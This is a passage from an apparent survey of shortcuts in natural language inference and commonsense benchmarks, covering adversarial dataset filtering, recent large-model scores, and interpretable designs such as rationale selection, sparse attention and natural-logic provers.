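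CommonsenseQA depends on such knowledge throughout. The full dataset draws on 12,094 different answer concepts from ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts, so its roughly 9,800 training questions are too few to teach a model about each concept even once. Training can also mislead a model, because several questions share a concept such as "river" but have different answers, and a model that has memorised one answer may repeat it for the others. When Talmor and colleagues kept all the questions about a concept together, in either the training set or the test set, ESIM's score rose from 32.8% to 40.4% and BERT's from 55.9% to 63.6%.

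Talmor and colleagues also tried to supply the knowledge without a pretrained language model. They gave a reading-comprehension network 100 snippets from a Google search for each possible answer, and it scored 32.0%. Vectors built partly from ConceptNet helped a method with no training, which picks the answer whose vector is closest to the question's. It scored 29.1% with them and 22.3% with GloVe. But in the trained bilinear model, the ConceptNet vectors did slightly worse than GloVe, even though ConceptNet was the source of the questions. (Later systems reason over ConceptNet's facts directly, one step at a time.)

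Pretraining worked much better. GPT, OpenAI's first pretrained language model, scored 45.5%, and BERT-large scored 55.9%. Talmor and colleagues estimated that more questions would also help BERT, but that it would reach only about 75% with 100,000, eight times as many as they had collected.

BERT's mistakes suggest that much of what it had learned was which words go together. In a sample of 100 questions, it correctly answered 77.7% of those whose wording gave a clue to the answer, as when "laughs" points to a sense of humor, but only 23.8% of those whose answer had to meet two conditions. Asked what a person can use to store a book while travelling, it might choose the Library of Congress, which stores books but can't be taken on a trip, over a suitcase.

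Some questions in commonsense benchmarks, such as how many hours are in a day, don't require common sense. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions from CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 by whether they involve commonsense knowledge. Many did not, and large language models did worse on the ones that did. A high overall score can therefore exaggerate a model's common sense.

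### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

In 2018 two groups found that a classifier could do well on inference tests without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI right, while always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% and 55.5% with a neural network. They tested ten datasets in all, and on six of them their model did better than always choosing the most common label. One of the six tested the roles that people and things play in an event. Their model scored 86.6% on it, higher than the 80.6% of the best published system that used the premise.

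The clues came from how the crowd workers wrote. When asked for a sentence that was definitely false, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said that the person was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many wrote about cats, probably because many of the photos show dogs. For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective such as "sad", which made neutral hypotheses longer. For a sentence that was definitely true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example in the instructions, "There are animals outdoors", may have given the workers this idea.

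These clues account for much of the simple models' accuracy. Bowman's network with summed word vectors scored 75.3% on SNLI, only 6 to 8 points higher than the classifiers given only the hypothesis. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ in other ways, but it suggests that relating the premise to the hypothesis added little to the network's accuracy.

Better models also relied on the clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three networks they tried, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

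McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that does use the premise. They suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. To find out, they built a test called HANS from sentence templates, with 10,000 examples for each of three versions of the shortcut:

- lexical overlap, where the premise contains the same words in any order: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor";
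- subsequence, where it contains them as an unbroken string: "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced";
- constituent, where they form a complete grammatical unit of it: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older networks, all trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly perfect where the shortcut was right but mostly scored below 10% where it was wrong, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT did best on word order but got 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and the object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

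Models trained on MultiNLI could rely on the lexical-overlap shortcut because few training examples contradict it. The training set has 2,158 examples that fit the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn an exception for negation and keep the shortcut. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced reliance on the shortcut. BERT could therefore learn to distinguish lexical overlap from entailment, but its high score on MultiNLI did not show that it had done so.

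### Benchmarks built to defeat models

Deleting the easy examples is a poor solution. Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a model can use it as a clue to those labels instead. Deletion also removes valid inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

Researchers began instead to use models to build the tests. *SWAG* (2018) has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a described scene. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) reproduces one in which a woman sits down at a piano on stage. The correct ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending has her in the crowd, watching the dancers. In a method called adversarial filtering, a program generated more wrong endings than the test needed, and a committee of models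 helped filter out the ones that were easy to detect. BERT reached human level on SWAG within months. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the process with the strongest models then available and argued that benchmarks should keep changing as models improve.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset that relied on people instead of a filter to find difficult examples. A writer received a premise and tried to write a hypothesis that a strong model would label wrongly, and other people checked that the writer's label was correct. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the examples collected so far, and that model became the target for the next round. The target was BERT in the first of the three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two.

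### The AfLite filter

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly what a filter removes. It follows an older test of 273 hand-written problems, on which models had reached about 90% accuracy. In one problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model must identify what "it" is. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

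Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions, mostly in pairs like this. Three other workers checked each question and rejected any that had an unclear answer or that word association alone could solve, which left about 53,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied a filter called AfLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, using another 1,000 to check its progress, and discard all 6,000.
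2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a vector. The vectors stay fixed from here on.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier to predict from the vector whether the first or the second option is right. Then have it predict the answers to all the questions outside the draw. Repeat this with 64 different draws.
4. Score each question by the share of its predictions that were right. In the first round, a question falls outside about 50 of the 64 draws. If 40 of those 50 classifiers get it right, it scores 0.8.
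5. Among the questions that score at least 0.75, remove the 500 with the highest scores.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

The filter ran for more than 60 rounds and left 12,282 questions. It removed one about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model can get this right by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. The tone of the words doesn't help with a question that the filter kept, which says that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

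Before filtering, the vectors of questions whose answer was the first option were clearly separate from those whose answer was the second. Along their main direction, the KL divergence between the two groups, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 2.53. AfLite reduced it to 0.12, while deleting the same number of questions at random reduced it only to 2.51, and a filter based on single giveaway words to 2.42. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes this as AfLite's main advantage, because earlier methods could remove only clues researchers already knew about.

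But the filter can remove questions that RoBERTa answers through real understanding as well as those it answers through shortcuts. Fine-tuning trains RoBERTa to produce vectors that let a simple classifier separate right answers from wrong ones. If RoBERTa correctly infers who had less time before school, a linear classifier can probably find the answer in its vector, and AfLite will delete the question. The remaining questions are hard for RoBERTa, for good or bad reasons. RoBERTa then scored between 59.4% and 79.1% on them, depending on how much training data it had, while people scored 94.0%. The filtering itself created part of the 15-point gap between RoBERTa's best score and the human score.

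### What large models score now

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large models on MultiNLI and ANLI in November 2026. The eight had no training on these tasks beyond whatever their pretraining included, while the RoBERTa models were trained on them. The MultiNLI score is from RoBERTa-base and the ANLI score is from RoBERTa-large.

| | MultiNLI (%) | ANLI, average of three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
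| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

MultiNLI no longer separates strong models from weak ones. RoBERTa-base, tiny by current standards, beats five of the eight models, probably because it learned from MultiNLI's training data how the annotators used the three labels. The best scores are also about equal to the 88.7% agreement between a single annotator and the majority, which leaves little room for improvement. On SNLI, Boufouss and colleagues got 91.6% from a fine-tuned model with only 0.8 billion weights. To match opaque models, an interpretable model therefore has to reach roughly 89% on MultiNLI, 92% on SNLI and the high 70s on ANLI.

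### How much of the gap is ability

The choice of test questions can make the gap between simple and pretrained models look larger or smaller than it is. CommonsenseQA gives the clearest measurement of this effect, because Talmor and colleagues tested the same questions with two sets of wrong answers. When they replaced closely related wrong answers with random concepts from ConceptNet, the bilinear model's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 74.8% and BERT's from 55.9% to 92.3%. BERT's lead shrank from 24.4 points to 17.5, so the related wrong answers accounted for about 7 of the 24.4 points. Even those 7 points are arguably fair, because the wrong answers were not chosen to make any particular model fail, and the test is partly meant to measure whether a model can distinguish related concepts such as a waterfall and a bridge.

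Shortcuts make weaker models look better than they are. DIIN beat a network that ignores word order by only 2.3 points on the easy MultiNLI pairs (87.6% to 85.3%), but by 8.3 points on the hard pairs (64.1% to 55.8%).

Adversarial selection also distorts the gap between simple and pretrained models. AfLite particularly disadvantages linear models because it deletes examples that a linear classifier can get right from RoBERTa's vectors. On ANLI, selection hid the lead of the early pretrained models because the writers kept looking for examples that RoBERTa got wrong. In the third round, BERT-large scored 43.5% and RoBERTa-large 44.4%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a linear classifier on only the words of the hypothesis, and it scored 42% to 43% on the three rounds. Given how the examples were selected, these close scores don't show that RoBERTa was no better at inference than the linear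 classifier.

The writers never tested their examples against the 0.8-billion-weight model that Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned, so its scores give a fairer measure. It scored 70.4% on the first round, slightly below RoBERTa-large's 73.8%, but beat RoBERTa-large by 8 and 11 points on the second and third rounds, which people wrote to defeat RoBERTa. Some of RoBERTa's low score is therefore due to how the examples were selected. But Qwen3.8-27B's average of 75.2% is more than 30 points above the word counter's, and selecting examples that older models got wrong can't explain a lead of that size.

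Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also measured how far today's models could rely on shortcuts. When they deleted every noun from the test pairs, RoBERTa kept 72% of its lead over guessing on MultiNLI but only 24% on ANLI. The seven large models that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Much of MultiNLI can evidently be solved without the nouns.

The models might have memorised a test as old as MultiNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight large models kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others, which suggests shortcuts rather than memory. With the nouns left in, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98%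 of the 148 pairs without the best-known clues. These pairs were fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those on which volunteers agreed with the intended label, but the models clearly can do the inference when the known clues are missing.

A readable model could reach 89% on MultiNLI partly by counting words like "nobody", but researchers could at least see this by inspecting its readable parts. They would need a good score on ANLI, or on new sentence pairs without such clues, to conclude that the model can also do the inference.

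## Models that select a few input words, 2016 to 2022

Sentence vectors with few non-zero entries were still hard to interpret, because nobody could follow how a network computed the entries. Another approach is to zero out most of the input text. The model selects a few words, called the rationale, and bases its answer on those alone. Anyone can read the rationale, even if the network that uses it is opaque.

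### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the first well-known model of this kind. It consists of two neural networks that learn together. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. A program then draws a 1 or a 0 for each word according to these probabilities, and the predictor sees only the words that got a 1. The training data contain texts and correct answers, but no marked words. Training minimises

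(prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. The λ₁ term is an L0 penalty on the number of selected words. The λ₂ term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, and Lei and colleagues made λ₂ twice λ₁. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a text involve two switches and cost 3λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 7λ₁. Three separate words involve six switches and cost 15λ₁, so the selector favours phrases.

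Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a review that gave appearance five stars, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". About 1,000 of the reviews had labels showing which sentences described which aspect. For appearance, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in the right sentences. For palate, it selected 7%, and 80% were in the right sentences. When words were picked by highest attention weight instead, 81% were in the right sentences for appearance and 65% for palate. The model predicted ratings nearly as well as a network that read the full text.

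People who like a beer's smell usually like its taste too, so a sentence about one aspect helps predict the rating of another. For the test, Lei and colleagues therefore trained their model on reviews whose ratings differed between aspects.

### Gradients through a yes-or-no choice

Training would be simple if the computer could average the loss over every possible selection. But a text of l words has 2ˡ of them, as *FR* (2022) points out, and an average beer review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, a method that draws a few selections and estimates the gradient as the average of

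loss × gradient of the log-probability of that selection

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. For example, if a single word has a selection probability p of 0.5, and the loss is 1 with the word and 3 without it, the expected loss is 3 − 2p. The true gradient is therefore −2, so training should raise p. If the program selects the word, the estimate is 1 × 1/0.5 = +2, which would lower p. If it leaves the word out, the estimate is 3 × (−1/0.5) = −6. These estimates average to −2, but half of the draws would move p in the wrong direction. The noise is far worse with 145 words. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained one version of Lei's model five times on film-review sentences, changing only the random seed, and its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

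The alternative is to make the choice continuous, so that the model can be trained with ordinary gradients. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores for "select" and "leave out" and then applies a softmax. Because the noise doesn't depend on the weights, gradients can pass through the calculation. However, the outputs only come close to 0, so the predictor still receives a little of every word. Rounding the outputs would prevent this, but rounding has no useful gradient.

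Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, found a way to get exact zeros. They called their distribution HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which it is based. It works in four steps:

1. The selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b.
2. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
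3. It stretches the range slightly with t = −0.1 + 1.2k, so t lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. It sets negative values of t to 0 and values above 1 to 1, then multiplies the word's vector by the result.

If a and b are both 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives 0, a u of 0.5 gives 0.575 and a u of 0.9 gives 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. The rest let part of the word's vector through. The probability of a zero also has a formula, so training can directly lower the expected number of selected words. A researcher can set a target, such as 10% of the words, and the program adjusts the penalty until the model selects about that share.

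On the palate ratings, 90% of the words HardKuma selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80% for Lei's method. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma scored 45.8% using about 40% of the words, while a network that used all the words scored 47.4%.

For natural language inference, Bastings and colleagues selected links between the words of the two sentences, because the answer depends on how the sentences relate. They started from a network that compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis, and used HardKuma to set most of these links to zero. Only 8.5% of the links stayed non-zero, and accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. An average SNLI pair has about 117 links, so a reader would have about 10 to inspect. This is a good result for a one-point drop in accuracy, but the links show only which words the model compared, and the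 network that judges each comparison is still opaque.

### Settling on the wrong words

Better gradients don't prevent the selector and the predictor from settling on a poor choice together. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explain this with a text of two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination:

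| | Predictor has learned from sentence 1 | Predictor has learned from sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector happens to pick sentence 2 early in training and the predictor learns from it. The loss is 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has not been trained on sentence 1. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither therefore switches, even though switching both would lower the loss to 1.

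Shifting probability gradually to sentence 1 doesn't help. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the two predictors have expected losses of 20 − 19p and 2 + 8p. Even if the better predictor were always used, the loss would rise from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1, and gradient descent doesn't move in directions that increase the loss. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss under the best predictor is always concave in the selection probabilities. Each fixed predictor's loss is linear in those probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave.

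The problem may barely affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of each beer review as a clue to the label. When the clue was right 70% of the time, a model of Lei's type predicted the smell label with 84.7% accuracy and picked the first sentence in 13% of reviews. When the clue was right 80% of the time, accuracy was still 83.3%, but the model picked the first sentence, which was almost never about smell, in 99.9% of reviews.

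Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training. Its input includes every word, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so its training covers the whole text. The selector learns from this second predictor, and an extra loss term keeps the two predictors' answers similar. After training, only the predictor that uses the selected words remains. With the 80% clue, A2R picked the first sentence in 30% of reviews and reached 85.8% accuracy. It failed when the researchers first trained the predictor for 20 passes on opening sentences alone and then used A2R to predict palate ratings. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R can't guarantee a good solution, and *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that all the earlier remedies only make the problem less likely.

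### Signalling through the selection

A selector can mislead readers even if it picks sensible words. It sees the whole text and learns from the same labels as the predictor, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, which is a form of leakage. For example, it could select "the" in every positive review and "a" in every negative one. The predictor would learn this code and answer correctly using only the selected words, but a reader couldn't learn from those words why the review was positive or negative.

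Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list other possible codes, such as selecting from the start of the text for one label and from the end for another. To look for such codes, they trained a separate classifier on only the pattern of selected and unselected positions. It recovered the decisions of Lei's model on 69% of IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and on 41% of news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg say this shows that the predictor could use the pattern, but doesn't prove that it does.

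In their other example, the selected word looks like a good reason. A review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It chooses "negative" because of that word but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, perhaps because its training rewarded selecting the words people would select. The predictor answers "negative", and to the reader this looks like an innocent mistake. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction through the selector. Yu and colleagues count it as a strength of these models that unselected words cannot contribute to the prediction, but this is true only of the predictor.

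The earlier *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds an adversary that tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and trains the selector to leave out nothing that would help the adversary. This would probably put "Iran" in the rationale. But the selector also predicts the label before choosing words, which makes a code easier to learn.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the reverse order, in which the model predicts from the full text and then selects a few words that lead the same predictor to the same answer. The selector can no longer influence the answer, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the rationale is now a post-hoc explanation, since the model would give the same answer without selecting one.

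### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues kept the original order but stopped training the parts together. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts. It then scores each word's importance to that classifier, for example by attention weight or by gradient, and keeps the words or the phrase with the highest scores. It then trains a new classifier on these extracts alone. The selection is final before this training starts, so no gradient has to pass through the selection, and the selector and predictor can't reinforce each other's poor choices.

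The table gives each method's best macro F1 score on each dataset. Macro F1 is similar to accuracy but gives each label equal weight. Lei's method and HardKuma each had two versions, one that selects phrases and one that selects separate words. FRESH had four, because Jain and colleagues tried both kinds of selection with attention weights and with gradients. All the models use BERT.

| | Average length in words | Share selected | Full text | Lei | HardKuma | FRESH |
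|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH nearly matched the full-text model on long texts, where it could keep many words (about 220 for a film review). On single sentences it kept about three words and lost 9 points. Its scores also varied much less between runs. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found that the scores depend on how importance is measured, but with a good measure FRESH scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

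The extracts were less useful to people. People identified the sentiment of a film review 92% of the time from FRESH's phrases alone, and 84% of the time from random phrases of the same length. FRESH doesn't rule out signalling either, since a classifier that has seen the full text and the labels still determines the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg recovered FRESH's decisions from the positions of the selected words slightly more often than guessing would, 54% of the time on IMDB and 35% on the four news topics.

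### Sparse attention

A simpler way to select words is to make a network's attention weights sparse. In many classifiers before BERT, a recurrent network turned each word into an internal vector, and an attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors. Replacing softmax with sparsemax sets many of the weights to exactly zero, and the words with non-zero weights serve as the explanation. Sparsemax needs no random draws, so training is no harder than usual.

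Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, found that replacing softmax with sparsemax in the attention layer did not reduce accuracy. Their network scored 86.3% on film-review sentences and 78.8% on SNLI with sparsemax, compared with 86.2% and 78.3% with softmax. To test explanations, an explainer passes a few words from the text to a "layperson", a simple linear model that uses them to predict the classifier's answer. The explanation is scored by how often the prediction matches that answer. Words chosen by attention produced more matches than words chosen by gradients or by deleting one word at a time, and making the attention sparse helped.

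*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion, objecting that attention weights apply to internal vectors, not to words. In "not a good film", the vector at "film" may already contain information from "not" and "good". An attention layer could put all its weight on "film", which would look like a one-word explanation even though the answer depends on all four words.

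They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a small two-layer transformer on three binary classification tasks: sentiment in IMDB reviews, sentiment in film-review sentences (SST) and the topic of newsgroup posts. They compared softmax with sparsemax, and also used sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity. They measured a word's importance mainly by the size of the gradient with respect to its vector. They checked this measure by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the prediction changed.

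The table gives three of their measures, each for IMDB, newsgroups and SST in that order. "Spread" is the normalised entropy of the words' influence on an internal vector. It is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. The other columns give the rank correlation between the attention weights and the importance of the words, and between the attention weights and the importance of the internal vectors.

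| | Spread | Agreement with words | Agreement with internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.80 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72, 0.68, 0.91 | 0.31, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72, 0.46, 0.63 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.88 |

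In the LSTM, sparse attention identified the influential internal vectors almost perfectly but the influential words much less well, because each internal vector mixes information from many words, as the spread column shows. In the transformer, sparsemax lowered the agreement between attention and the influential words on all three tasks, and on IMDB the agreement fell further as Meister and colleagues increased the sparsity.

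They also trained networks to make their attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 90% to 76% when only the attention could change, but stayed at 90% when the whole network could change. Training can evidently move information from one internal vector to another, so the vector with the highest weight does not necessarily represent the word at its position.

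Finally, Meister and colleagues tested whether sparser attention made the prediction depend on fewer words. Influence remained widely spread across the words at every setting, so they found no small set that determined the answer. They write that the spread grew with sparsity, but the correlations they report are negative (−0.41 to −0.94), which implies that it shrank. The networks were small and the tasks easy, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance.

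The two results are compatible because Treviso and Martins tested whether someone could guess the model's answer from the selected words, while Meister and colleagues tested whether those words caused it. In the Iran example, "disappointed" would communicate the answer perfectly without being the reason for it. Calling a model interpretable requires the causal test, and sparse attention did poorly on it.

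### Inference and commonsense questions

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. Two of them, e-SNLI and CoS-E, add marked words to SNLI and CommonsenseQA, the tasks on which simple models had fallen behind. The pipeline in the table consists of two BERT models trained separately, one to find the words people marked and the other to answer from them.

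| | e-SNLI (macro F1, %) | CoS-E (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with the full text | 96.0 | 48.7 |
| Lei's method, also trained on the marked words | 91.7 | 47.7 |
| Lei's method, trained on answers only | 90.3 | 47.6 |
| Pipeline | 73.3 | 34.4 |

On e-SNLI, Lei's method scored 4 to 6 points lower with selected words than with the full text. The full-text score is higher than the roughly 92% that strong models get on SNLI, so these figures are best compared only with each other. The location of the marked words can also reveal the label. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction and at least one word of the premise for an entailment, but for a neutral pair they were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis. A selector that imitates them selects nothing from the premise only when the pair is neutral, so its selection identifies every neutral pair.

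On CoS-E, Lei's method came within about a point of the full-text model, which got fewer than half of the questions right, while people get 89%. Accuracy means little here, because the version trained on answers alone scored almost the same even though its training broke down and its selections had no overlap with the words people had marked.

DeYoung and colleagues also measured whether a few words were enough for the full-text model. Their sufficiency score is the probability the model assigns to its answer given the full text, minus the probability it assigns to the same answer given only the selected words. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and lower scores are better. They averaged the score over selections of up to half the text. With words ranked by LIME, a post-hoc method, the score was 0.09 for film reviews but 0.39 for e-SNLI, not much better than the 0.49 for random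 words. The e-SNLI model had not been trained on fragments, which may account for some of the drop, but the same was true for film reviews.

A long review repeats its verdict many times, so a model can ignore most of the words. But for a sentence pair in e-SNLI, a model may need nearly every word, in its original order, to tell who did what to whom. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise doubt that summarising the input suits natural language inference at all.

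With commonsense questions, the most important information isn't in the text. In the question about catching water from a river, a selector could pick "cup upright", "catch water" and "sunny day", all the right clues. But the answer is "waterfall" because water falls there, and that fact is somewhere in the predictor's weights, so no selection of words from the question can show it. The people who marked the words for CoS-E also wrote explanations in their own words, which can state such a fact, but ERASER uses only the marked words.

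## Models that reason in explicit steps, 2019 to 2025

Selected words show what a model read, but not how it got from those words to its answer. Other designs split the problem into steps and show the result of each one. For natural language inference, the steps are mostly edits to a sentence or judgments about its parts. For commonsense questions, they are links between everyday facts, or explanations written by a language model. An opaque network still does some of the work in all these designs, so it matters which steps a person can read.

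### Proof by word substitution

Natural logic is a way to prove that one sentence follows from another by editing the words of the first, without translating either into symbols. In 2009 Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning applied it to natural language inference (NLI) by looking for a chain of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. If every edit preserves truth, the premise entails the hypothesis.

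Whether an edit preserves truth depends on where the word stands. If "Every healthy person plays sports" is true, so is "Every healthy woman plays sports", which means that a narrower word can replace "person". With "plays sports" it is the other way round, and only a broader phrase, such as "does something active", is safe. Arrows mark the difference: ↓ for words that can become narrower and ↑ for words that can become broader. This is a proof that the sentence entails "Some woman plays sports":

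1. Every↑ healthy person↓ plays sports↑. This is the premise.
2. Every healthy woman plays sports. "Person" has a ↓, and a woman is a kind of person.
3. Some healthy woman plays sports. "Every" has a ↑, and "some" claims less than "every" (provided that there is at least one healthy woman).
4. Some woman plays sports. A noun after "some" has a ↑, so it is safe to make it broader by deleting "healthy".

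The order matters because deleting "healthy" from line 2 would give "Every woman plays sports". That doesn't follow, since a noun after "every" has a ↓.

*NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) describes a program that searches for such proofs. A parser works out the grammar of the premise, and the program then puts an arrow on each word. It takes replacements from ConceptNet and from WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of which. The rules don't cover some rewordings, such as "tall man" to "man who is tall", so a small pretrained model called ALBERT compares phrases from the two sentences. The program treats a pair as equivalent if ALBERT gives that a probability above 0.85. A relative of BERT guides the search by measuring how close each edited sentence is to the hypothesis. If the program reaches the hypothesis, it answers "entailment". If not, it looks for signs of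 contradiction, such as "sleeping" in one sentence and "running" in the other, and answers "neutral" if it finds none.

NeuralLog was right on 90.3% of the test pairs in SICK, compared with 86.7% for BERT and 84.4% for the best system that used logic alone. SICK has about 10,000 pairs of simple sentences, many of which differ in only one or two places. On MED, which consists mostly of ↑ and ↓ inferences, NeuralLog scored 93.4% and a BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 44.7%. BERT got only 22.8% of the ↓ pairs right, probably because it favoured the broader sentence regardless of the word's position. Extra training examples of ↑ and ↓ inferences raised its overall score to 71.6%.

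A reader can check every line of a NeuralLog proof, but some lines rest only on ALBERT's score for two phrases, and no one can interpret how ALBERT computes that score. NeuralLog's accuracy on SICK depends substantially on ALBERT, falling to 71.4% without it and to 74.7% without the logical rules.

The bigger obstacle is coverage. One of the earlier logical systems had a precision of 98% on SICK but a recall of only 58%, so its proofs were nearly always right, but it missed about four in ten of the pairs it should have proved. NeuralLog missed fewer. It failed on "One man is doing a bicycle trick in midair" and "The cyclist is performing a trick in the air" because it had no rule that a man doing a bicycle trick is a cyclist. Its parser also made mistakes on long lists of colours. Open text exposes many such gaps, and each one makes the program more likely to answer "neutral". In the SNLI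 pair about the driver who leaps from a burning car, no dictionary of word kinds links the leap to "escaping danger". Chen and colleagues tested NeuralLog only on SICK and MED.

### Labels for each part of a sentence

Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, kept the logic but let a network make each judgement. Their program cuts the hypothesis into spans, roughly one for each noun phrase. For each span, BERT reads the premise and that span, with the rest of the hypothesis hidden, and predicts whether the premise entails it, contradicts it or leaves it open. Fixed rules then give the answer for the whole pair:

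- contradiction, if the premise contradicts at least one span;
- neutral, if it contradicts none but leaves at least one open;
- entailment, if it entails them all.

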